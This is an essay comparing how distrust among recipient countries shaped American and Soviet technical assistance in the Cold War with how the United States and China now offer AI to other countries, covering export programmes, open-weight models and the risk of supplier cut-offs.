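# How recipient distrust shaped Cold War technical assistance, and what it suggests for the spread of AI

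## Technical assistance in the Cold War: who offered it and who received it

Technical assistance is help that one country gives another through expertise, training and demonstration. It became a regular part of foreign policy during the Cold War. The United States announced a worldwide programme in 1949, and the Soviet Union began a competing one in 1954. Both courted poorer countries in Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, many of which had just left a European empire or were about to. Governments there wanted the skills and equipment, but many believed that the giver had hidden aims, would exploit their dependence or would not keep its word. This recipient distrust affected which offers they accepted, on what terms, and how much they used the help. The United States and China now offer artificial intelligence to other countries, so this history has some practical relevance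 again.

### Technical assistance, capital aid and know-how

In a message to Congress on 24 June 1949, President Harry Truman said that poor countries needed two kinds of help (Truman Library, 1949). The first was "technical, scientific and managerial knowledge", such as medical and educational advice, surveys of natural resources and help with economic planning. The second was machinery, equipment and money for ports, roads, irrigation and factories. Technical assistance provides the first kind of help, and capital aid provides the second.

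A small American mission that had worked in Liberia since 1944 is a plain example of technical assistance. Truman described it in a speech to the American Newspaper Guild, a journalists' union (Truman Library, 1950). Five Americans laid out roads, mapped the country's timber, helped to open an iron deposit and advised on growing rice, cocoa and palm oil. The usual example of capital aid is the steel plant at Bhilai in central India, which the Soviet Union equipped and financed on credit.

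Know-how is the practical skill needed to run, repair and improve a technology, and people usually pass it on in person. Truman's speech contains a good case of this too. Malaria had emptied 104 villages in the Terai, a rich farming district of northern India. A World Health Organization team arrived in April 1949, sprayed the district with the insecticide DDT and trained local workers to continue. Anyone could have shipped the DDT. The ability to keep the mosquitoes down after the team had gone home was the know-how. (Truman was selling a programme when he told these stories, and he made no comparison with villages that had no foreign help. His results, among them a sevenfold rise in cash income in one Liberian village, are illustrations and little more.)

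In practice, technical assistance and capital aid were hard to separate. Truman argued that technical surveys had to come before large investments, and that investment brought technical assistance with it. Soviet aid came largely as whole plants, along with engineers and training. The distinction still matters for distrust, because a country can own a steel mill outright and yet depend on foreigners to keep it running.

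### Point Four and the American agencies

Truman announced the American programme in his inaugural address on 20 January 1949. He listed four courses of action in foreign policy. The fourth, in Speakola's transcript, was "a bold new program" to share American scientific and industrial progress with "underdeveloped areas", and it became known as Point Four. It had a wartime precedent in the Institute of Inter-American Affairs, a government body that employed 1,400 people on food supply, health and sanitation in Latin America and planned its projects jointly with local staff. Extending that model to the rest of the world was a large step, and in March 1949 White House advisers were complaining that they still had no idea what the government would do.

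Truman asked Congress for up to $45 million for the first year. Congress debated the proposal for about a year, and he signed the authorising act on 5 June 1950. The first appropriation was $34.5 million, according to his statement of 8 September 1950 (Truman Library 1950). Most of it was to pay for sending experts abroad and bringing trainees to the United States, while the participating countries supplied local staff and further funds. The Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Western Europe, received $2.25 billion that year.

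The State Department set up a Technical Cooperation Administration to run Point Four, and in October 1950 Iran became the first country to sign an agreement. By 1953 the agency had about 1,500 technicians in 35 countries and a budget of $155.6 million. American universities did part of the work under contract. For example, they sent public health advisers to Iran and home economists to colleges in India.

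The agency's place in the government kept changing. During the Korean War, Congress put it under a new Mutual Security Agency, which reported to the President and oversaw both military and civilian aid. President Dwight Eisenhower abolished both agencies in 1953 and merged their work into a Foreign Operations Administration, which was followed by an International Cooperation Administration in 1955. In November 1961 the government created the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which inherited 6,400 American staff in field missions. Advisers in villages may have noticed little of this, but a suspicious foreign ministry had reason to notice that, from 1951, the same office in Washington oversaw both the agronomists and the military aid.

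### The Soviet programme

Under Joseph Stalin the Soviet Union gave little to countries outside the communist bloc. Soon after his death in March 1953, his successors began offering low-interest credits, usually repayable over 12 years at about 2.5 per cent. They also offered turnkey plants (complete factories that the supplier designs, equips and starts up before handing them over), Soviet specialists to build and run the plants, and places at Soviet universities.

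Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, and Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party, presented the offer in person on a month-long tour of Asia at the end of 1955. In *Trip to India, Burma and Afghanistan* (1956), they reported the results to the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. India was to get a million tons of rolled iron and steel over three years, along with industrial plant, and the Soviet Union would buy more Indian goods. Burma would get help with irrigation, a farming project and some factories, and would pay in rice. If the rice did not cover the bill, it could pay the rest in kind over several years. These were attractive terms for a government short of dollars. The visitors also promised to build and equip a technological institute in Rangoon as a gift, and Burma's prime minister, U Nu, gave rice and other products in return. Bulganin took care to add that the Soviet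 Union was willing to share its economic experience with India and had no wish to impose it.

Later projects were far larger. The Soviet Union gave Egypt about $325 million in credits for the Aswan High Dam, and Soviet engineers worked on steel mills in India, Egypt and Iran.

### How large the programmes were

*Economic Aid Flow from the USSR*, a recount of the first fifteen years from 1954, puts Soviet commitments to non-communist countries at over $6 billion and deliveries at $2.7 billion. The CIA's *Aid and Trade Activities of Communist Countries in Less Developed Areas* (1971), which also counts aid from China and Eastern Europe, gives $11.9 billion promised and about $5 billion delivered by the end of 1970. By either count, less than half of the promised aid had arrived. Much of the gap must be the ordinary delay in building dams and steel mills. The CIA was also a rival's intelligence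 service, and it estimated recent deliveries partly from construction schedules. Even so, the shortfall would have mattered to a finance minister who had planned around the promised total.

At the end of 1960, the Soviet Union, its allies and China had roughly 6,400 civilian technicians in developing countries. That was about as many as the American field staff USAID inherited a year later, though the American figure covers all mission staff, not only technicians. By 1970 the CIA counted 10,300 Soviet civilian technicians, 8,100 Chinese and about 5,200 East Europeans. Many of the Chinese were building a railway between Tanzania and Zambia, and some of these may have been labourers. China committed about $710 million in new aid in 1970, more than all the other communist donors together, and it charged no interest.

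Training reached more people than visiting experts did. Between 1956 and 1970, about 47,300 students from developing countries went to communist countries for academic study, 25,800 of them to the Soviet Union. By the end of 1969, more than 150,000 workers had trained on the job at Soviet project sites. CIA analysts believed that few returning graduates had reached positions of influence at home. They also reported that officials in the students' own countries were generally satisfied with the education, and that applicants outnumbered places.

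These American and Soviet totals rarely cover the same years or the same kinds of help, so they show rough scale but cannot rank the donors. The civilian totals also leave out military aid. Communist countries promised $7.7 billion in military aid between 1955 and 1970, and in 1970 the Soviet Union committed about $650 million to Egypt alone. The United States also gave large amounts of military aid, most visibly to allies such as South Korea.

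### Why the donors said they were giving

Truman opened his message of June 1949 with the "grinding poverty" of many millions of people, which he called one of the greatest challenges in the world, but quickly moved to American interests. He argued that as poor countries grew richer, they would buy more American goods and supply Europe with products it needed for its recovery. Frustrated countries might "turn to false doctrines", by which he meant communism. He was blunter when he spoke to the Newspaper Guild a year later, three days after North Korea invaded South Korea. Without a vigorous programme, he said, the United States could lose hundreds of millions of people to communism by default. He also wanted customers for American surpluses: "I want to keep this factory organization of ours going at full tilt".

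In the same speech, Truman called Point Four "a successor to the old colonialism idea, the exploiting idea" of earlier centuries. He clearly meant a replacement, but a listener who already distrusted him could take "successor" to mean "heir". The details of the 1949 message could have deepened that distrust. Recipients would have to pay a substantial share of the cost of the technical help. Washington was also negotiating treaties to protect American investors against unfair treatment, and Truman wanted a government bank to insure them against expropriation. He promised to ask for no special privileges for American capital, and private investors probably needed these protections before they would invest. The protections would still have worried a government that intended to nationalise its mines. India's delegation to the United Nations criticised the programme as a way of shipping raw materials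 to industrial countries.

The Soviet Union promoted its assistance by contrasting it with the West's. Khrushchev told the Twentieth Congress of the Soviet Communist Party in February 1956 that the new states "need not go begging" to their former oppressors for modern equipment, because they could get it from socialist countries without any political or military commitments. He then gave the strategic reason for this aid, saying that Soviet readiness to help was a major obstacle to colonial policy because it forced the Western powers to make concessions of their own.

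The agreements that Bulganin described contain no political conditions, and he said that Soviet dealings with Burma ruled such conditions out. But the Soviet visits were also political. India and Burma signed joint statements with their guests condemning military blocs, a position that both countries already held and that suited Moscow because the blocs in question were Western. The visitors backed India over Kashmir, which Pakistan also claimed, and supported Afghanistan's demand that the people of Pushtunistan, a border region inside Pakistan, should be able to express their own will. Pakistan, which had joined two Western alliances, could hardly have seen Soviet help to its neighbours as disinterested.

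By the same standard, the two donors look much alike. Both wanted poor countries to be better off and to stay out of the other's camp. Truman was more open about the commercial return, while Soviet leaders promised more firmly that their aid came with no strings attached, which gave recipients a stricter test to judge them by.

### Why new states were suspicious

European empires had also sent engineers, agronomists and doctors and promised development. Britain's Colonial Development and Welfare Act of 1940 put public money into health, schooling and farming in the colonies. After the war, the British government set out to clear some three million acres for groundnuts, mostly in Tanganyika (now part of Tanzania), chiefly to relieve a shortage of cooking fat in Britain. It abandoned the scheme in 1951 at a cost of about £36 million. People in the colonies who had watched this had reason to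 ask whose needs the next experts had come to meet.

Delegations from 29 Asian and African countries met at Bandung, Indonesia, in April 1955. The final communiqué of the Asian-African Conference (1955) called colonialism "in all its manifestations" an evil to be ended quickly, and accused some colonial powers of denying their subjects basic rights in education and culture. Ceylon's prime minister, John Kotelawala, had upset several delegations by counting Soviet rule in Eastern Europe as colonialism, and "in all its manifestations" was a compromise that all of them could sign.

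The delegates still wanted foreign help, but they wanted to change who controlled it. They acknowledged that aid from outside the region had made "a valuable contribution" to some countries' plans, and they asked for more of it through the United Nations and the World Bank. They also agreed to supply one another with experts, trainees, pilot projects and demonstration equipment, and to set up their own national and regional institutes for training and research. They welcomed offers of training in the peaceful uses of atomic energy, which the United States had begun to promote under the name Atoms for Peace. In the same paragraph they asked for adequate Asian and African representation on the executive of the planned international atomic agency. Their ten principles for relations between states included non-interference, respect for sovereignty, and no pressure by one country on another. They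 also asked states not to use collective defence arrangements to serve "the particular interests of any of the big powers".

Bandung included countries that did not follow non-alignment, the policy of joining neither superpower's alliance while dealing with both. Turkey, Pakistan and the Philippines attended as American allies, and communist China and North Vietnam were also there. The non-aligned states held their own first summit in Belgrade in 1961. Washington disliked non-alignment from the start. It declined to send even an unofficial observer to Bandung, and the American government was "generally appalled" by the meeting, according to History.com's *The Bandung Conference concludes*. In 1956 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, publicly called neutrality immoral in all but exceptional circumstances. Khrushchev praised it that same year, which was easy for him because the neutral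 states were declining to join Western pacts.

Non-alignment was partly a moral position and partly a way of managing suppliers. The historian David Engerman, whose book *The Price of Aid* (2018) follows American and Soviet aid to India through the archives of all three countries, found a document in which senior Indian officials on a mission to Moscow wrote that they were "diversifying dependence". They expected to go on depending on foreigners and hoped to spread the risk. In his interview with Walker (2018), *Development Politics and India's Cold War Triangle*, Engerman adds that non-alignment never had a single meaning, and that aligned countries such as Pakistan also competed for aid.

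In *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism* (1965), Kwame Nkrumah, the president of Ghana, argued that a state can have all the outward signs of sovereignty while outsiders direct its economy and, through the economy, its politics. He thought this worse than colonial rule, because a colonial power had to justify its conduct at home and could give its subjects some protection against rivals, whereas neo-colonialism meant "power without responsibility". He described aid to such a state as a revolving credit that goes out from the donor, passes through the recipient and comes back as higher profits. Nkrumah wanted to stop rich countries from using their financial power to make poor ones poorer, but he did not want to shut out foreign capital, and he defended co-operation with both capitalist and socialist states.

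Nkrumah's main target was the West, above all the United States, but his definition would fit any outside power that gained that sort of control. The definition is hard to test because almost any aid gives the donor some influence, and Nkrumah does not say clearly when influence becomes rule from outside.

The Indian evidence supports him only in part, because Indian officials were often using the donors. In *India played US-versus-Soviets to get development aid, but gave up state power*, a review of Engerman's book for ThePrint, Sadhana Singh describes how the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis brought in foreign economists to advance his own plans for heavy industry under public ownership, and how Homi Bhabha, the leader of India's atomic energy programme, played the Soviets against the Americans. Yet Engerman concludes that the Indian state lost authority, because ministries with their own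 foreign backers could pursue projects against the wishes of the cabinet or the planners. Engerman disagrees with the harsher reading of neo-colonialism in that he does not think either superpower set out to weaken the Indian state. The Indian government suffered the consequences anyway, because it had far more at stake than the donors did.

Recipients repeatedly made the same few complaints about both superpowers: conditions attached to the help, its sudden withdrawal, hidden intelligence or military aims, and too little local control over what the donors had built. American and Chinese offers of AI can prompt all of the same complaints.

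## What the United States and China offer other countries in AI

By December 2026 both the United States and China had an organised offer of AI for other countries. The American offer is mostly a list of commercial packages, which officials promote abroad and sometimes help buyers to finance. China's consists of free models from Chinese companies, state loans and grants, and a seat in a new international organisation. (American officials now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, so some of their programmes have changed names since they began.)

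### The American AI Exports Program

President Donald Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program on 23 July 2025, and the Department of Commerce launched it on 21 October, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The programme aims to keep the United States ahead in AI and make other countries less dependent on the technology of American adversaries. Commerce invites consortia of companies to assemble complete AI packages and picks the ones it considers to be in the national interest. American officials then offer these to foreign governments and companies from what the department calls a "menu".

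Each package must cover five layers: hardware (chips, servers and cloud services), data preparation, models, security, and applications for fields such as farming, schooling or health. *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), from the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, sets out who may supply them. An American company must lead each consortium. American content should make up at least 51 per cent of the value of the hardware, and Americans should own most of any company whose models go into the package, with some leeway for open-weight models from friendly countries. Companies from "countries of concern", a legal category that chiefly means China, may not join as members, subcontractors or local partners, and packages may not include their open-weight models.

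Foreign companies can take a larger part as "national champions", but only with special approval and only in packages for their own countries. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, gives the example of Mistral, the French AI developer, which could supply the models in a package for France. Mistral could not supply them as a national champion in a package for Senegal.

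A consortium on the menu gets introductions to foreign officials, quicker review of export licences and priority referrals to federal lenders, but the International Trade Administration made clear that a place on the menu guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. The financing comes from other parts of the government. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists new programmes at agencies including the Export-Import Bank and the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation, and a fund at the World Bank to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported a further $200 million from the State Department for AI smartphones in the Indo-Pacific.

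Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed on 30 June 2026. Former Commerce officials had expected far more, according to Politico reporting cited by GPPi. On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia. One includes Salesforce, an American business software company, which is offering its cloud platform, data management tools, and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models (Stan 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for a single deal without covering all five layers. It is too early to count sales.

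It is also hard to tell how much the programme will add. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, argued that in India, where American cloud companies already sell AI, an official channel might only slow them down. Chavez, who has held policy posts at Google and Microsoft, saw more use for the programme in poorer countries that American companies would otherwise neglect.

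The selection rules only partly favour those countries. An application is stronger if it targets a market where buyers are choosing between American and Chinese technology and American officials could influence the choice. A poor country that China has ignored therefore has a weaker claim on American attention. Cold War aid often worked this way too, which gave recipient governments a reason to keep the rival superpower interested.

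The packages also depend on chips. Commerce sets the export rules for these, and in November 2026 it loosened and tightened them within days. It agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). On 19 November, three days after it published the menu, it began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives a higher than normal risk of diversion as the reason. Companies with American parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can bring chips into São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one. Commerce is now courting Brazil and Indonesia, which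 GPPi had named among the markets where it expected the exports programme to concentrate, while treating both as a security risk.

### The Tech Prosperity Corps

The part of the American offer that most resembles Point Four is small. On 20 February 2026 the Peace Corps, which has sent American volunteers abroad since 1961, announced the Tech Prosperity Corps. Its volunteers will spend 12 to 27 months in schools, health offices and farm advisory services, helping people use American AI. MeriTalk reports a target of up to 5,000 volunteers and advisers over five years. That is on the scale of Point Four in its early years, though the volunteers may have less experience, since a two-year technical degree is enough to qualify.

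Volunteers go only to countries that buy AI through the exports programme, already host the Peace Corps and ask for the help. The Peace Corps said on its recruitment page, *Tech Prosperity Corps*, that service could begin in autumn 2026 at the earliest, after the first sales. But Commerce did not choose any consortia until mid-November, and volunteers start with three months of training, so probably few, if any, were at work by early December. The Peace Corps appears to have published no count.

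Jayne Cravens, who writes about volunteering and development, has long supported volunteers who bring technology to poorer communities. But in *The Trump administration wants Peace Corps volunteers to promote AI tech companies* (2026), she called the Peace Corps scheme "corporate shilling" and objected that it would teach communities to rely on unreliable tools for the benefit of American companies. Meicen Sun of the University of Illinois expected the volunteers to act as "on-the-ground promoters" in markets where China was already ahead in marketing, according to MIT FutureTech's *The Peace Corps is recruiting volunteers to sell AI to developing nations* (2026).

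The Peace Corps' description gives these critics some support. Volunteers may help a government work out where buying AI would have the most effect. Professionals from partner companies will mentor the volunteers, and the companies that develop the applications may hire them afterwards. A ministry would be wise to get a second opinion on their purchasing advice. But the sample assignments also include training hospital staff, developing privacy procedures and adapting tools to local languages, all of which would pass on know-how if the volunteers do them well. It is also not unusual for training to be tied to a product, since Soviet engineers usually came with Soviet plants.

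### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Pax Silica is a group of countries that the United States formed in 2025 to make AI supply chains less dependent on China. Its members have signed a declaration to work together on minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing, logistics and AI models. By September 2026 the group included over two dozen countries and the European Union, according to CNN's *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026). Germany, the European Union and Kazakhstan joined in June. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods among members, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

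Chavez thinks Pax Silica gives its members a better position than the exports programme gives its customers. A customer depends on American supplies, which Washington can cut off. A member that refines minerals or makes components has something the others need, so a quarrel would hurt both sides. This is plausible for a country like Kazakhstan, which has critical minerals and cheap electricity for data centres. A country with neither, and without the industry to take part, would gain little leverage by joining.

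China's leader, Xi Jinping, launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 founding countries that include Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. It offers members a voice in setting regional and global AI standards. The United States had already opposed this kind of project in February, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, urged governments at the summit in India to reject global governance of AI.

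Beijing promotes the organisation as open and inclusive. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) quotes the Chinese embassy in Washington as saying that "AI should not be owned by major countries." In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, explains that Beijing has to court other countries to build a coalition, while Washington can be selective because it already has a network of allies. The organisation is only a few months old, and nobody yet knows how much say its smaller members will have. Kazakhstan joined both groups within three weeks, although Washington expects Pax Silica members to stay out of rival initiatives.

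### Chinese models, loans and grants

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish models that anyone can download, alter and run. They do so partly because American controls kept the best chips from Chinese developers, who also had less capital than their American rivals. CNN's analysis describes open models as their way of competing. Beijing has since made the models a selling point of its diplomacy. They resemble a gift from a private firm more than state aid, and the Chinese government can take credit for them abroad even though it did not entirely plan them.

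Eric Olander, who edits the China-Global South Project, a research agency, thinks a cheap Chinese model may be more useful to a developer in a poorer country than a slightly better one that needs an expensive subscription and a foreign cloud provider. He doubts that the companies that make these models will earn much from them. The profits may go to Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies that sell the equipment and services around the models and already have distribution networks in many of these markets.

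Chinese state funding for AI follows an older pattern. AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary in Virginia, found that China had provided official grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Chan and Tang, who reported the figure, name Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya among the top recipients. Six of the seven are African, and China was already building a railway in Zambia in 1970. The figure counts countries rather than money, combines loans with grants, and might include a good deal of ordinary digital infrastructure, because "enable" is a loose word. Still, it shows that China was funding AI-related projects across much of the developing world before the American exports programme had a menu to offer.

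China has also run AI workshops for officials from developing countries, but their scale is hard to establish. The United States has a specific target of 5,000 volunteers but has not yet carried out its plan.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and who can switch them off

A hosted model runs on computers that belong to its developer or a cloud company. The customer sends a request over the internet and gets an answer, but never has a copy of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their strongest models this way. The provider can monitor use, change the model, or close an account within hours. Its government can also order it to cut off foreign customers, as the US government temporarily did in June 2026 with Anthropic's most advanced models.

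Customers can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and run the model on any suitable computer. The developer cannot take those copies back. If Beijing told Moonshot to stop releasing models, the copies already running in Lagos or Jakarta would keep working.

In practice a country's exposure depends on the machines as well as the model:

| What the country uses | Who abroad can stop it | What the country keeps |
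|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider or its government | Its own data, if it kept copies, and what its staff have learned |
| Open-weight model on a foreign company's cloud | The cloud company or its government | The model, which it can move to other machines |
| Open-weight model on its own computers | Nobody, though the developer may publish no newer version | The working system |
| Imported chips in its own data centre | Nobody can easily take them back, but the supplier's government can refuse further exports | The chips, until they wear out or fall behind |

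The American and Chinese offers overlap. Chinese companies also run hosted services, and the American exports programme accepts open-weight models as long as they are not Chinese. Many recipients use technology from both countries. In September 2026 the Saudi AI company Humain unveiled a platform it had built on a Chinese open model, and Saudi Arabia has a deal with the American company Nvidia for advanced chips. Washington could stop further chip shipments, but the Chinese developer cannot withdraw the model.

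Both governments know that buyers worry about this. Kratsios has made AI sovereignty a theme of the American offer, and told the summit in India that "real AI sovereignty means owning and using best-in-class technology". Chavez argues that this covers only the last stage, where the buyer decides how a system works locally and what rules apply to it, while the chips, the leading models and much of the cloud remain under American control. By February 2026 Kratsios's office had not guaranteed uninterrupted access or mentioned exit rights that would let a buyer carry on if American policy changed. European officials call the danger of such a change a "kill switch".

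Several American companies had raised much the same concern with Commerce. In comments on the exports programme, they asked what would happen to customers if the government disrupted their service. The companies want to sell these packages, so they had little reason to invent the concern. Chavez suggests published terms for any suspension and practical rights to move to another supplier. The International Trade Administration asked for neither when it invited proposals in April.

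Open weights are an advantage of China's offer because they remove the worry about the model, but they do less to ease worries about the equipment. A government that runs a Chinese model on Huawei servers will need Huawei for parts and repairs, and can expect trouble if relations with Beijing worsen.

### How far the Cold War comparison holds

The most obvious similarity to the Cold War is the rivalry, which Washington admits to as openly as Truman did. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". The rules of the American exports programme exclude China. China has no such rule for its open models, which even North American companies such as Airbnb and Shopify use. But its new organisation also helps to gather countries around Beijing, and China gains if they come to rely on Chinese technology.

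The commercial motive has also carried over from Truman's day. GPPi points out that American companies have invested heavily in AI data centres and that their investors increasingly want revenue, which foreign sales would provide. Chinese equipment makers similarly stand to gain from the spread of Chinese models.

The United States and China both promise development, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. In India, Kratsios said that developing countries were falling behind and should adopt AI in health care, education, farming, energy and public services. Truman's 1949 message could have included a similar list, and there is no reason to think the hope is insincere. China, like the Soviet Union before it, makes the firmer promise about its intentions, presenting its offer as open to all and free of domination.

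A country can own a data centre today and still rely on foreigners for new chips, newer models and the people who know how to keep it working, much as Cold War aid recipients sometimes owned steel mills they could not run alone.

AI announcements deserve the same caution as Soviet promises of aid did, and finance ministers should plan around what has arrived. Kazakhstan's deal for a "data center valley" involving Nvidia is worth "up to" $10 billion, the Tech Prosperity Corps may send "up to" 5,000 people, and a consortium the United States is offering has yet to find a buyer.

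### Where AI differs from Cold War aid

Cold War donors offered cheap credit and subsidised experts, whereas most AI is sold. Chavez expects most American AI exports to go through ordinary commercial channels, outside even the exports programme. This should reduce suspicion of hidden aims a little, because a company's profit motive is easy to understand and buyers can compare prices. But companies have no duty to serve countries that cannot pay, and private ownership does not keep governments out. The American CLOUD Act lets the authorities compel a provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored, and Chinese law also obliges companies to help the state. Rich buyers are probably better off than they would be with aid, but poor countries may get fewer offers, which makes Chinese loans and grants look more valuable.

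Distrust is more reasonable now than it was in the Cold War because AI services can be withdrawn faster. A Cold War donor had to recall its people and stop its shipments, and what it had already built stayed in place. A hospital that depends on a hosted model could lose access in an afternoon and have nothing left to work with. However, a buyer can often replace a hosted model with a competitor's far faster than it could replace a steel mill. That advantage shrinks if the buyer has taken chips, cloud, data systems and applications from a single consortium. The American rules let buyers take some of these layers without the others, and a cautious government has good reason to do so.

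Open-weight models have no close Cold War equivalent. The nearest is a set of blueprints, but blueprints were of little use without a factory and engineers, while a downloaded model needs only suitable computers and a few competent people. Recipients can keep using a model they have downloaded even if the giver stops supplying new ones, which removes much of the fear of a cut-off. But the giver also loses control of the model and cannot repair a faulty copy or stop a harmful use, which matters to the user's neighbours. Access to future versions still depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish them and on Beijing continuing to allow it.

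Rich allies are now among the recipients, along with wealthy Gulf states such as Qatar. Aid to allies has a precedent, since the Marshall Plan for Western Europe was far larger than Point Four. But Europeans now worry about American control of technology in terms similar to Nkrumah's. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Chan and Tang that access to advanced AI for countries like Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". Neither country was ever an American colony, so memories of empire cannot fully explain recipient distrust. Depending on a supplier whose policy keeps changing seems to be enough to cause it.

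Rich buyers have mixed effects on poorer countries. The European Commission already has a framework for buying cloud services that favours less reliance on technology from outside the European Union. If buyers of that size obtained firm guarantees against interruption, poorer countries could ask for the same terms. But rich buyers also compete with them for the same chips and can pay more.

Individuals and companies can also adopt AI without asking their governments. A Point Four agronomist or a Soviet steel plant required at least an agreement between two states, but a programmer in Nairobi needs only an internet connection to download a Chinese model or open an account with an American provider. Official distrust therefore has less effect, because a minister can keep a model out of schools but will struggle to keep it off people's phones. Governments also have less bargaining power, because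 they cannot easily withhold business that their citizens already give to foreign suppliers. Engerman found that Indian ministries with foreign backers could bypass the cabinet, and private companies can now do something similar much more easily. Governments still control public contracts, land, electricity and mining rights, which are what the larger suppliers want from them.

Finally, recipients have more suppliers to choose from. Dhanani (2026), in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, lists India and the Gulf states alongside China as growing sources of AI technology for poorer countries, and France is also a supplier through Mistral. Recipients can therefore spread their dependence more widely than most governments could in 1960, which should help them. How much it helps will depend on what the new suppliers themselves rely on. American chips are central to India's own AI systems, and the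 Gulf states are buying them in large numbers, so a country that turns to either may still be exposed to decisions in Washington.

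## Conditions on aid, refusals, and bargaining between rival donors

Recipients' first complaint was usually about conditions, meaning what a country had to do, buy or avoid in return for help. They often raised it while the two sides were still drafting an agreement. Governments objected both to the conditions themselves and to not knowing in advance what they would be.

### What the donors asked for

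The Mutual Security Act of October 1951 is the clearest American example. A country that took military help under the act had to promise to contribute to "the defensive strength of the free world". A country that took only economic or technical help had to promise to promote international good will and to take whatever steps it and Washington agreed on to remove causes of international tension. Read literally, this second promise committed a government to very little, since it could always decline to agree. But nobody knew what Washington would propose later, and a neutral government had to explain to its parliament why it was signing up to an American security law.

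Indonesia's foreign minister, Ahmad Subardjo, secretly accepted the longer, military version in January 1952. When other politicians found out, the uproar brought down the cabinet within weeks. The next government settled for economic and technical help on the milder terms.

Another American law of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the communist bloc. From the end of 1952, Ceylon sold rubber to China in exchange for rice, and the United States withheld aid until 1956. China paid well above the market price for the rubber, so Ceylon may have gained on the exchange.

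Other conditions restricted where recipients could buy goods and how they could ship them. From 1959 the United States, worried about its balance of payments, increasingly required borrowers to spend American loans on American goods. A 1954 law already reserved half of government-financed cargo for American ships. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq compared prices for twenty development projects in Pakistan in the 1960s and found that goods from the tied source cost about 50 percent more than the best international bid. A loan on those terms is worth much less than its face value, and a finance ministry that worked this out would reasonably wonder whether the loan was meant to help the recipient or the donor.

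Soviet credits bought only Soviet goods, so Moscow tied its aid at least as tightly as Washington did. Moscow asked for no alliance and often took repayment in cotton, rice or jute, which spared the borrower's dollars. But the two governments had to negotiate the value of the goods they exchanged. Burma found in 1956 that it had committed rice it could by then have sold for cash, and that cement from the Soviet bloc was arriving faster than the port of Rangoon could store it before the monsoon. Western traders also reported that Soviet bloc countries were reselling Egyptian cotton at a discount in Egypt's own markets. Soviet aid thus carried lighter political conditions than American aid, but its economic cost was harder to see.

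### Burma, Cambodia and Indonesia refuse American aid

Burma gave up American aid in March 1953 because of a dispute over Chinese Nationalist soldiers. Thousands of them had retreated into eastern Burma after losing the civil war to the communists, and they were attacking Burmese troops. Ministers in Rangoon suspected, correctly, that the United States was helping the soldiers. On 20 March the American ambassador, William Sebald, urged the prime minister, U Nu, to treat the soldiers and the aid programme as separate issues.

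Nu called the decision to end the programme "unalterable", according to *The Ambassador in Burma (Sebald) to the Department of State* (Sebald, 1953). He complained that Burma had kept the dispute out of the United Nations for two years, largely because it understood that Washington wanted it to, and that nothing had happened. But he hoped that aid might resume once the soldiers had left, and he agreed that Sebald could try to rewrite the press release so that it gave no offence. On 23 March the Burmese foreign ministry replaced its original letter with one that ended the programme on 30 June and gave no reason.

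Burma could fairly easily afford to refuse American aid. The programme had been running at around $10 million a year, and the Korean War had pushed up the price of rice, Burma's main export. The government hired the American engineers and economists whom the programme had been paying, and kept many of them for years. It evidently distrusted the American government more than it distrusted American know-how. Burma missed the money more when rice prices fell in 1954, and the fall helped push it into barter deals with the Soviet bloc. By 1957 it was borrowing from Washington again.

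Cambodia's refusal in November 1963 was more public. Its ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, accused the United States of backing the Khmer Serei, an armed opposition group that broadcast attacks on him from South Vietnam. He first said he would refuse all American aid from 1 January. Then police caught a member of the group entering the country, and after the man confessed, Sihanouk demanded that the aid end immediately (Smith, *Cambodia's Foreign Policy*, 1965). China praised the decision and offered support.

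Sihanouk was giving up about $18.8 million in economic aid for 1963 and a military programme worth $10.4 million the year before, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Alignment With China Feared*. Some historians count the army's loss of American equipment among the grievances behind the coup that removed him in 1970.

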